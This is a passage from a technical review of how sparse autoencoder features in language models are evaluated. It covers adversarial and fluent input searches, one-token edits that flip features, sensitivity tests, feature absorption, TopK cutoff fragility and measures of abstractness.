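*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how well the gradients predict good swaps for 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens, a swap near the top of the list was hardly more likely to improve the activation than one near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. Many other good swaps, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had very poor gradient rankings.

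Searches also get stuck on texts that no single swap can improve. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by 20 percent of the feature's highest activation in ordinary text. Another run might find a false firing that the first one missed, so one failed search is weak evidence that the label is right.

### Demanding fluent text

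Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) added the fluency penalty to GCG in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They could not tell in advance how large λ should be, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), develops several texts at once, each with a different λ. This produces texts ranging from natural ones with modest activations to gibberish with very high ones. With their settings, one run tests 76,800 candidates.

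"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" applied evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) to neurons in Pythia-12B, including one in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example"), the misspelling "exmaple", and odd combinations such as "ie example, if" and "example f.ie.". Optimised prompts with about the same cross-entropy as ordinary text had activations 1 to 1.5 units above anything in a sample of 500 million tokens. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases that rarely occur together.

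These prompts could easily have made the neuron look more specific than it is. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5. The search aimed for the highest activations, so it mostly missed the range where the label "phrases about examples" fails. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not represent how a neuron normally behaves. The highest activation also varied greatly between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs.

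*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* describes an early use of EPO on SAE features, in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model. Most prompts matched what the top-activating examples suggested. For a feature provisionally labeled "something is prohibited", EPO produced prompts about meetings, so the experimenters concluded that their label was wrong. For a repeated-token feature, it produced a prompt containing the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat anything.

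The second result may come from an error in the test. The search maximised the match between the model's vector and the feature's decoder direction, not the encoder's output, so a text could score well without activating the feature. Anyone who uses an optimised input as a counterexample should first run it through the encoder.

### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared search methods on 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the features by hand to cover low, medium and high levels of three properties:

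- **Density** is the share of tokens on which the feature fires.
- **Vocabulary diversity** is the range of words that activate it, from a single word to many related concepts.
- **Locality** describes whether it fires sharply on single tokens or across a whole passage, as a feature for French text might.

This gives 27 combinations, and the benchmark has at least two features for each. Graham and colleagues left out features that fire on more than 2 percent or fewer than 0.001 percent of tokens.

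They also developed two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically gives GPT-4o the current texts and prompts it for new variations. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations, along with some random ones, and uses a second language model to fill in the rest. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o each feature's Neuronpedia label and top examples and asked it to write a text that would activate the feature, without any search.

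The main results include only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table gives average activations for the Gemma features as a multiple of the highest activation among the stored examples from ordinary text.

| Method | Average activation |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 |
| EPO | 3.11 |
| GCG | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o, no search | 0.45 |

GCG produced no text in the permitted range for about a fifth of the features, and GPT-4o produced none for about a quarter, so the averages do not cover exactly the same features. Even so, the three EPO methods produced higher activations than the stored examples on about 95 percent of features or more, so the highest activation in a sample of text can be far below what the feature can reach. The advantage of the two new methods grew most with vocabulary diversity, possibly because a feature that responds to many words gives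 a search more ways to combine them.

Cardoso and colleagues compared methods on 486 features. Their own method, ADAPT, usually beat both GCG and EPO. GCG beat EPO on 63 percent of the features, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without regard to fluency, while ContextBench excluded most of GCG's output as unnatural.

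Some texts that ContextBench accepts as fluent are not very fluent. Graham and colleagues chose the cross-entropy range to match human writing, and human ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy. However, Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token pieces of ordinary text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. A text at 9 would be almost five standard deviations above that average, although Thompson and colleagues measured cross-entropy with a different language model.

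Some searches improved on existing labels. The top examples for one feature suggested that it fires on recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past. For another feature, GPT-4o wrote texts based on the Neuronpedia label, but they barely activated the feature. The search found that this feature mostly fires on the number "1".

### Changing one word

Searches that start from nothing usually look for whatever activates a feature most. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much a feature's behaviour can change when a single token in an existing text changes. They varied two things:

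| | One feature | The whole population |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | Switch a feature on or off | Make the most active features differ as much as possible from the original text's |
| **Targeted** | Switch a feature to its state in an unrelated text | Make the most active features match an unrelated text's |

For the population tests, Li and colleagues compared the *k* most active features for each text, where *k* is the number that the unrelated text activates. If $I_k(x)$ is the set of these features for text $x$, the overlap between two texts is

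$$\frac{|I_k(x_1) \cap I_k(x_2)|}{k}$$

They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of up to 131,000 features. The texts came from four datasets: AG News (business headlines, with sports headlines as the unrelated texts), SST2 (positive and negative film reviews), a generated set of sentences about art and science, and AdvBench (harmful and harmless instructions). For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they selected 200 pairs of texts that initially had little overlap.

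After each text, they added the words "The previous sentence is about" and read the SAE's features at the last token, so the changed word could affect the features only through the model's processing of the whole sentence. For a text of *n* tokens, they ran *n* + 1 searches, one to replace each token and one to add a token at the end, and averaged the results.

In the targeted tests of individual features, these changes switched on more than 60 percent of the chosen features and switched off about 90 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that replacing one token had a success rate of 59 to 61 percent for switching features on and 85 to 86 percent for switching them off.

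The table shows how far some features moved in a ranking of all an SAE's features by activation, where rank 1 is the most active.

| Original text | Change | Feature | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | "bounce" to "estate" | 2109 | 9,715 | 9 |
| Colgate to cut workforce | "to" to "mycelium" | 86163 | 4 | 1,247 |
| Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent | "Percent" to "Explanation" | 29857 | 8 | 3,006 |
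| … Alan Arkin being better than he is in this performance | "than" to "computer" | 6836 | 8,351 | 15 |

Replacing a single word also changed larger groups of features. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the headline's feature overlap with one about the runner El Guerrouj from 27 to 61 percent. When "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, replaced "Depot" in a headline about Office Depot's profits, only 24 percent of the original top features remained.

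The success rates do not apply to randomly chosen features. In the targeted tests, Li and colleagues picked features that were strongly active for one text of a pair and inactive for the other, so they already knew that some text could activate each feature. In the untargeted tests, they tried to activate the features with the lowest activations and never succeeded, which they attribute to dead features that no input can activate.

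### Does an optimised input show that a feature is not specific?

As in the Michael Jordan example, one wrong firing refutes a strict label but doesn't show how often the label is wrong. A wrong firing on an optimised input is even weaker evidence about specificity, because people may never write anything like that input. For example, "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" is unlikely to appear in any newspaper, so a wrong firing on it would barely change the feature's specificity in ordinary news.

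The number of attempts also matters. In the tests of individual features, Li and colleagues' search could try up to 1,000 candidates at each position. If one candidate in 1,000 activated a feature by accident, 1,000 random tries would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and using gradients to choose candidates would raise that chance. A useful control is to search for inputs that match directions with no known meaning, using the same number of attempts.

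Thompson and colleagues ran a similar test on random directions in Pythia-12B. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found texts that matched these directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When they kept cross-entropy below 6, the best ordinary text matched slightly better than the best optimised text. A search can therefore get a high score from a direction that nobody has reason to label, especially if it can use gibberish.

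Li and colleagues' list of changed headlines identifies features by number, without labels, so readers can't tell whether any firing was wrong. Feature 2109, which became active when the headline about Google shares was changed to include "estate", is also active for "Owners Seek Best Ballpark Deal for Expos". If it responds to property deals, both firings may be reasonable. The results do show that a feature's activation can depend heavily on one word. To show that the feature is not specific, someone would have to write down a label and judge the changed texts against it.

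#### Inputs far from ordinary text

A common objection is that features can't be expected to behave sensibly on text unlike anything the model or the SAE saw in training. Limiting the search to one token weakens this objection but does not remove it, since most of the changed headlines are ungrammatical. In a more natural test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini replace one word with a synonym, in 50 different ways for each text. On average, the overlap with the original top features fell to between 66 and 73 percent, but none of the individual features they were tracking switched on or off.

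In the synonym test, the set of most active features was unstable even under harmless edits, so a list of top features is an unreliable summary of a text. But the strongest individual features stayed active, which suggests that switching one off usually takes a deliberately chosen word. In the earlier version of the paper, optimised one-token replacements switched off about a third of the strongest features.

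Three raters compared GCG's prompts for 60 features with labels written by Cardoso and colleagues and with top examples from ordinary text. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any of the ordinary text did looked like gibberish, but they nearly always contained a recognisable version of the feature's pattern. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not make its prompts noticeably easier to interpret. A search that reaches a very high activation is therefore more likely to find the feature's real trigger than a meaningless accident.

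After a search finds an input, a tester should also delete tokens one at a time, leaving out those that don't affect the feature's activation, and judge the feature's label on what remains. Most searches fix the length of the text in advance, so they have to fill every position, even if some tokens have no effect. *Evil twins are not that evil* examines machine-generated prompts that control what a language model writes next. The last token is often intelligible and strongly affects the output, while a small share of the earlier tokens can be removed without changing it.

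#### Interference that no SAE could avoid

In a model with superposition, properties have overlapping directions, and a search can exploit the overlaps. The vectors in Pythia-12B have 5,120 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size have a dot product of about 0.014, positive or negative. Suppose a text has 50 unrelated properties, each present at a strength of 1 and each overlapping by this amount with a feature's direction. In ordinary text, the positive and negative overlaps would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. A search could instead look for 50 properties that all overlap positively, for a total of 0.7. If the feature's threshold were 0.5, it would fire only on the optimised text.

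In this example, even a feature with a perfect direction and a perfect label would fail. Finding some input that activates a feature is therefore weak evidence about whether one label is better than another. The strength of the activation and the number of changes needed are better evidence, because imitating a strong firing takes many overlaps of this kind, and one new word cannot easily supply them all. Li and colleagues' success rates count any change between zero and a positive activation, so a barely active feature counts as much as a very active one. Reporting each false firing as a share of the feature's usual maximum would be more useful.

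#### Changes in the model's own reading

The SAE might also be reporting a real change in the model. The encoder's weights are fixed, so if an edit changes the vector from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h}'$, the feature's value before its threshold changes by exactly

$$\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot (\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})$$

A feature cannot move from rank 9,715 to rank 9 unless the model's vector has changed. Researchers need to test whether the model's interpretation of the text has also changed.

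In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues used a language model to compare summaries that the tested models wrote before and after successful edits. It found no significant difference in 93 to 100 percent of cases. For the final version, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise a text's broad category from the model's vectors, for example whether a headline was about business. After the edits, the share of texts in that category that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 1.8 points for headlines.

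These checks are good evidence that the models still recognised the general subject, but they are too coarse to rule out a narrower change. For example, a headline about Google shares is still a business headline after "estate" replaces "bounce", although the model may now also represent something about property. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the differences they found between layers mainly to the language models, not to the SAEs. Some edits optimised for one model also changed another model's features, though less strongly, as expected if part of the effect comes from how language models process the new word.

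A more precise test would use a probe for the feature's concept instead of for the dataset's broad category. If the feature fires on the edited text but a good probe doesn't detect the concept, the error more likely comes from the SAE. Removing the feature, as in the Michael Jordan example, could also show whether its activation affects the next words.

#### Going back to ordinary text

Casper and colleagues' traffic light example suggests a way to get better evidence from an optimised input. The tester works out what in the input activates the feature, then tests that as a rival label on ordinary sentences. For instance, if the feature fires on "exmaple" in an optimised prompt, the tester can check whether it also fires on the same misspelling in emails and forum posts.

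ContextBench's celebrity feature would be a good one to test. A tester could collect passages about famous people from earlier centuries and passages about their obscure contemporaries. If the feature fires only on the first group, the label "recent celebrities" is too narrow. The tester could then randomly sample the feature's firings in ordinary text to estimate what share involve people who are not recent, which the search alone cannot measure.

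## Inputs that should make a feature fire and do not

Automatic searches look for text that makes a feature fire wrongly. A feature can also have low sensitivity, meaning it fails to fire on much of the text that contains its concept.

Suppose a concept is present in 1,000 tokens of a sample. One feature fires on all of them, another fires on a random 100, and neither fires on anything else. Both have a specificity of 100 percent, but the second misses 90 percent of the concept. Its firings look just like the first feature's, so reading them would not reveal the problem. The missing information is how often the concept occurs:

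$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept}) = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fires}) \times \frac{P(\text{fires})}{P(\text{concept})}$$

A program can count how often Arabic script occurs, but for a concept such as brain science, someone has to find the relevant passages without using the feature.

### Finding the concept in ordinary text

In *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson used a language model to find passages that should make a feature fire. They studied the four Claude 3 Sonnet features that Templeton and colleagues had tested for specificity. For each feature's concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for relevance, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept passages rated at least 9, and counted a feature as detecting the concept in a passage if it fired on any token.

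The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to provide enough passages. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions failed to fire in most passages about their concepts, even under this lenient rule. The brain sciences feature did not fire in a passage about proteins that may stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist attractions feature did not fire in one about Angkor Wat. Yet in the earlier test, these features' strong activations had all fitted their labels well.

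Other features covered some of the gaps. One tended to fire near the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every passage about attractions with a rating of at least 9. But Turner and colleagues could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining features, so the SAEs may not capture everything the model represents about these subjects.

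The concepts in this test were broad. A feature for one branch of neuroscience would fail to fire on most passages about brains, but that would not make it a bad feature. A narrower label would remove many of its misses. A test can separate faults in the feature from faults in the label only if it does not use the label.

### Writing similar text without a label

Tian and colleagues developed such a test. For each feature, they:

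1. Ran 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and the SAE, and recorded where the feature fired.
2. Chose 15 firings: the ten strongest, and five drawn at random, with stronger firings more likely to be drawn.
3. Cut each passage down to the firing and the ten tokens on either side.
4. Gave the 15 excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and had it write new texts with the same shared traits and the same amount of variety.
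5. Ran ten of the new texts through the model and recorded the share on which the feature fired.

That share is the feature's sensitivity score. In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

The main results come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers sampled 10,000 features from a 1-million-feature SAE trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 2,061 met the requirements for the test, and most of those had high sensitivity.

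Each feature also received an interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use the feature's label to predict which passages activate it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 of at most 0.2. So about 6 percent of the features with apparently excellent labels failed to fire on at least half of the new texts.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for any one feature. If each text had a 70 percent chance of activating a feature, the feature would still score 0.5 or lower about 15 percent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would score 0.2 or lower only about 0.2 percent of the time, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 worst cases. Eight of those 23 features never fired on the new texts. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because their texts opened with the words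 meant to activate them, leaving no context before those words.

Interpretability and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24), and how often a feature fired told the researchers almost nothing about its sensitivity (−0.06).

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad imitations. To check this, human raters compared 102 texts with examples that activated a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 percent of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the examples. They said the same of 83 percent of the 24 texts that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated to the examples, and none of the 16 texts written for other features closely related.

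The inputs that failed therefore looked like good imitations to a reader. Some of these features may still respond consistently to a narrower pattern that people do not notice. Either way, the feature misses text that its label appears to cover, which matters to anyone relying on the label.

The test can also make a feature look more sensitive than it is. If a mathematics feature never fires on algebra, none of its 15 excerpts will be about algebra. GPT-4.1-mini is prompted not to introduce kinds of variation that the excerpts lack, so the new texts will probably leave out algebra too. The feature could then get a perfect score despite never firing on algebra.

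### Features that need more context

To qualify for the test, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens, and on at least 90 percent of its excerpts after the researchers had shortened them. Many features failed the second requirement, probably because they depend on words further back. For instance, the "board" feature that Kissane and colleagues studied needs an earlier "blackboard" or "chalkboard", which an excerpt with ten tokens of preceding context would often leave out.

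Without this filter, a feature could get a low score just because the new texts were too short for it. But the filter also limits the results to fairly common features that respond to nearby words. Among features with enough examples, it excluded 51 percent in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent in those with 1 million. It would be especially likely to exclude features that follow an argument or a plot over several paragraphs, and their sensitivity remains unknown.

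### Wider SAEs have less sensitive features

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with different numbers of features (widths). Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. The share of texts a typical feature missed therefore roughly doubled, from 6–8 percent to 13–15 percent.

The filter removed more features from the wider SAEs, which could have distorted this comparison. But sensitivity still declined with width when the researchers made the filter stricter or looser, and when they reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix of common and rare ones. In a separate collection of smaller SAEs, with 4,000 to 65,000 features each, sensitivity fell with width in all seven designs tested.

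Researchers often prefer wide SAEs because they reconstruct the model's vectors better and their features get higher interpretability scores, but neither measure would reveal the loss of sensitivity.

### Feature absorption

One cause of missed firings is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific feature fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) while looking for features that track the first letter of a word, which is a convenient test because the correct answer is always known.

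Researchers trained a probe for each letter on Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors to detect words that start with that letter, then looked for the SAE features that best matched each probe. In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

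Feature 1085 also supplies the information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction.

To see whether the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one feature at a time. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The feature for the word "short" was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature normally supplies.

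### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ its direction for the word "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles. At "short", the model's vector is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. At another S word that has no feature of its own, such as "sandal", it is just $\mathbf{s}$. An SAE can reconstruct both vectors perfectly in two ways:

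| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the S feature | $\mathbf{s}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ |
| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | $\mathbf{w}$ | $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$ |
| What fires on "sandal" | S feature | S feature |
| What fires on "short" | Both | Only the "short" feature |
| Sparsity penalty on "sandal" | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

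The penalty is each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, as in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. Absorption reduces it by about 30 percent on "short" without adding reconstruction error. To keep the S feature from firing on "short", the SAE only needs to change the feature's encoder weights from $\mathbf{s}$ to $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{w}$. Their dot product with the vector for "sandal" is still 1, but their dot product with the vector for "short" is 1 − 1 = 0.

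Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a simpler penalty, the sum of the activations. They describe the degree of absorption with a number δ, from 0 for separate features to 1 for full absorption. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both properties and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, the average penalty is

$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\,p_{11}$$

Each increase in δ lowers the penalty, provided the specific property ever occurs, and reconstruction stays perfect, so training moves towards full absorption. The same argument applies whenever a specific concept implies a general one, as "pig" implies "mammal".

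The researchers also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one property could occur only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two but did not affect the other two. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising activation, because absorption lets another feature be active within that limit.

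Absorption can be partial. When the general property varied in strength, the general feature sometimes still fired alongside the specific one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. So a feature can activate weakly on text that fits its label perfectly, and a threshold that removes weak activations would make the feature appear to miss that text.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues collected words whose first letter the probe identified but the main SAE features for that letter missed. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple example of such a score, in which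 the main feature misses three of ten words that start with S and other features cover all three, so absorption is 30 percent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

These rates are probably too low. The method requires the main features to be completely inactive and a single feature to take their place, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several features replace them. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer.

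*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) removed these limits by measuring each feature's contribution along the probe's direction instead of its effect on the answer. It compared seven SAE designs at widths of 4,000 to 65,000 features. Absorption got worse with width in six of them and increased only slightly in the seventh, the Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of features, and the smallest group has to reconstruct the model's vectors without the rest, so a more specific feature outside that group cannot make up for a general feature inside it that fails to fire.

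Absorption probably contributes to the loss of sensitivity in wider SAEs, since an SAE with more specific features has more ways to replace a general one. It does not seem to explain all of the loss, because Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs too. But Karvonen and colleagues tested absorption only on first letters, while Tian and colleagues tested sensitivity on whatever concepts the sampled features had. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of related concepts.

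Some researchers use the word "absorption" for almost the reverse problem. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, the specific concepts lose their features: apple, banana and pear merge into a shared direction for fruit. Suppose *k* fruits are present at once, each differing from the shared direction by a component of length α, and each active feature costs λ. Separate features cost λ*k* and reconstruct the vector exactly. A single fruit feature costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²*k*, so it is the cheaper choice when

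$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This formula predicted the changeover to within about 5 percent on artificial data. It requires at least two specific concepts in the same vector, so it does not apply to "short", where there is only one. Rates of absorption in this sense are not comparable with those for first letters.

### Labels with unpredictable exceptions

Someone who reads the text where feature 6510 fires would reasonably label it "starts with S". If they then found that it misses "short", they could change the label to "starts with S, except 'short'". But other S words may have features of their own, and each could be another exception. The accurate description is "starts with S, except where another feature covers it", and applying it requires knowing what the SAE's other features do.

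The exceptions look arbitrary because the concept doesn't determine them. "Short" starts with S as clearly as "sandal" does, and is an exception only because this SAE has a separate feature for it. An SAE of a different width could have different exceptions.

Feature splitting also leaves a label incomplete, but in an understandable way. In another SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Neither would pass a strict test of "starts with L", but a short correction to each label fixes this.

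A tester can check whether absorption caused a miss by looking at which other features fire on the same token and whether their decoder directions point partly along the concept's direction. If a probe detects the concept but no active feature contributes to that direction, the SAE has failed to capture the concept. If a good probe doesn't detect the concept either, the model may not represent it there.

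Once the tester has found the features responsible, combining them with the general feature recovers the missed cases. This adds no false firings if the specific concept always implies the general one, since every firing on "short" is also a firing on an S word. Finding all of these features is difficult because most concepts that people want to monitor lack the complete list of right answers that exists for first letters. A general feature for deception could fail on one familiar kind of deception because that kind has its own feature, and the user might not find out in time.

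Absorption could also make interventions unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter the model reported by switching off the main feature for the correct letter and switching on the main feature for a different letter. This worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Switching off the main feature would not remove the original letter if another feature still supplied that letter.

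### Features near the cutoff

Rewording a text can also stop a feature from firing even when no other feature has taken over its concept. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* top-scoring features. They call *k* the active budget. A feature just inside the cutoff can drop out when a paraphrase slightly changes the scores.

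They had GPT-4o paraphrase ordinary texts, checked the results by hand, and measured how often features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Common features nearly always stayed active, but those they called rare, which fired on between 0.5 and 5 percent of the sampled vectors, often did not. To find the cause, they trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features.

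| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget (*k* = 32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288 features) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Increasing *k* from 32 to 128 reduced sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while width made little difference. Reconstruction improved as *k* increased, so tuning the SAE for reconstruction alone would have led to the setting with the least reliable rare features.

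A larger *k* selects weaker features, whose scores lie close together. The last feature selected and the first one rejected had scores within 0.01 of each other in about 10 percent of texts at *k* = 32 and in 54 percent at *k* = 128. Firings closer to the cutoff were also more likely to disappear when the text was paraphrased. Among the eighth of firings closest to the cutoff, 94 percent disappeared, compared with 0.6 percent of the eighth farthest away.

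A feature can also stop firing for reasons other than competition for places. When *k* is large, the cutoff is often below zero, and a feature then drops out when its own score turns negative, whether or not others have overtaken it. Borderline firings are also fragile in JumpReLU SAEs, where each feature has its own threshold instead of competing for a place. In one such SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 62 percent of the firings nearest the threshold disappeared after a paraphrase, compared with 1.5 percent of those farthest from it.

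These results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features per token, but the two tests covered different firings. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest firings, which are usually far from any cutoff, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues also counted firings that barely qualified. Allowing more active features could reduce absorption while adding many fragile weak firings. The paraphrase study also averaged the model's vectors over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from single tokens. In its widest SAE for GPT-2 small, nearly three-quarters of the working features fired too seldom to be classed even as rare.

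### Repairing the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues first tried to widen the gap at the cutoff for all features. This made matters worse: rare-feature sensitivity fell by 15.6 points, and the reconstruction error quadrupled. They then added a more targeted term to the training loss, using pairs of original texts and paraphrases. For each feature that is active on the original, the SAE pays a penalty unless the feature's score on the paraphrase exceeds those of the features just below the cutoff by a small margin. In simplified form, the penalty is

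$$\lambda \, \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (a_i - B)\bigr)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, $B$ is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, γ is the required margin, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The repair raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts that the researchers used to choose the settings. On 856 new texts, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, which means the repair recovered about a sixth of the missed firings, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

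It had much less effect on other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in an SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and fell by 0.8 points in one for Gemma 2 9B.

Part of the gain on GPT-2 may come from features firing more readily in general. In a further check, the share of rare features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0 to 75.5 percent. The share also rose, from 45.2 to 50.7 percent, on a paraphrase of a different text, where there was no particular reason for the features to fire.

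## Why abstract features are harder to activate reliably than concrete ones

Features are most likely to fail paraphrase tests when people can express the concept without any particular word. Most texts about Michael Jordan contain his name, and a paraphrase usually keeps it. "It may rain", "I wouldn't bet on it" and "the data point both ways" all express uncertainty but share no distinctive word. Researchers often find that a feature labelled "uncertainty" or "reasoning" fires on a few familiar phrases and misses other expressions of the concept. The feature may be poor, but the label or the test may also be at fault.

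### What makes a concept abstract

Psychologists usually call a concept concrete if people can see, hear, touch, smell or taste it, and abstract if they can't. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) gives apple, house and trampoline as examples of concrete concepts; absurdity, luck and realism as abstract; and inflation and espionage as in between. It also cites human concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words.

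This definition is a poor guide to how hard a feature is to activate. Nobody can touch a Thursday, but a tester can activate a Thursday feature by typing the word. Being followed at night is something a person can see and hear, yet a story can convey it without any particular word. For testing features, it is more useful to call a concept abstract to the extent that:

- people can express it in many different wordings
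- no list of words covers those wordings
- the evidence for it is spread over a long stretch of text.

A named person scores low on all three. Reasoning scores high because a proof, a diagnosis and a chess plan use different words, and one sentence from any of them may not show that the writer is reasoning. ContextBench groups features by similar properties, namely their vocabulary and how locally they fire.

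Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, found a way to measure the third property. For a token on which a feature fires, they calculated how much the activation $f_i$ would change if the input vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ at each position $t$ changed slightly. They turned these influences into shares and took the entropy of the shares:

$$J_t = \left\|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right\|_2^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

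$H$ is the feature's nonlocality, measured in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the influence, 1 if two tokens share it equally, and 7 if all 128 tokens in the window do, so $2^H$ is the equivalent number of equally influential tokens. The table shows four features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, each measured on its strongest activations.

| Label | Nonlocality (bits) | Equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|
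| References to individuals named Robert | 0.98 | 2 |
| Conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes | 1.44 | 3 |
| Conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty | 3.20 | 9 |
| Conditional language and uncertainty expressions | 5.09 | 34 |

The last three labels mean almost the same thing, so a tester with only the labels would write the same sentences for all of them. But one of these features depends on about as little text as the "Robert" feature, and another depends on a whole passage. An abstract label is therefore weak evidence that the feature is abstract. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features labelled "beauty", one of which fires on the word itself and the other on descriptions of beautiful scenes.

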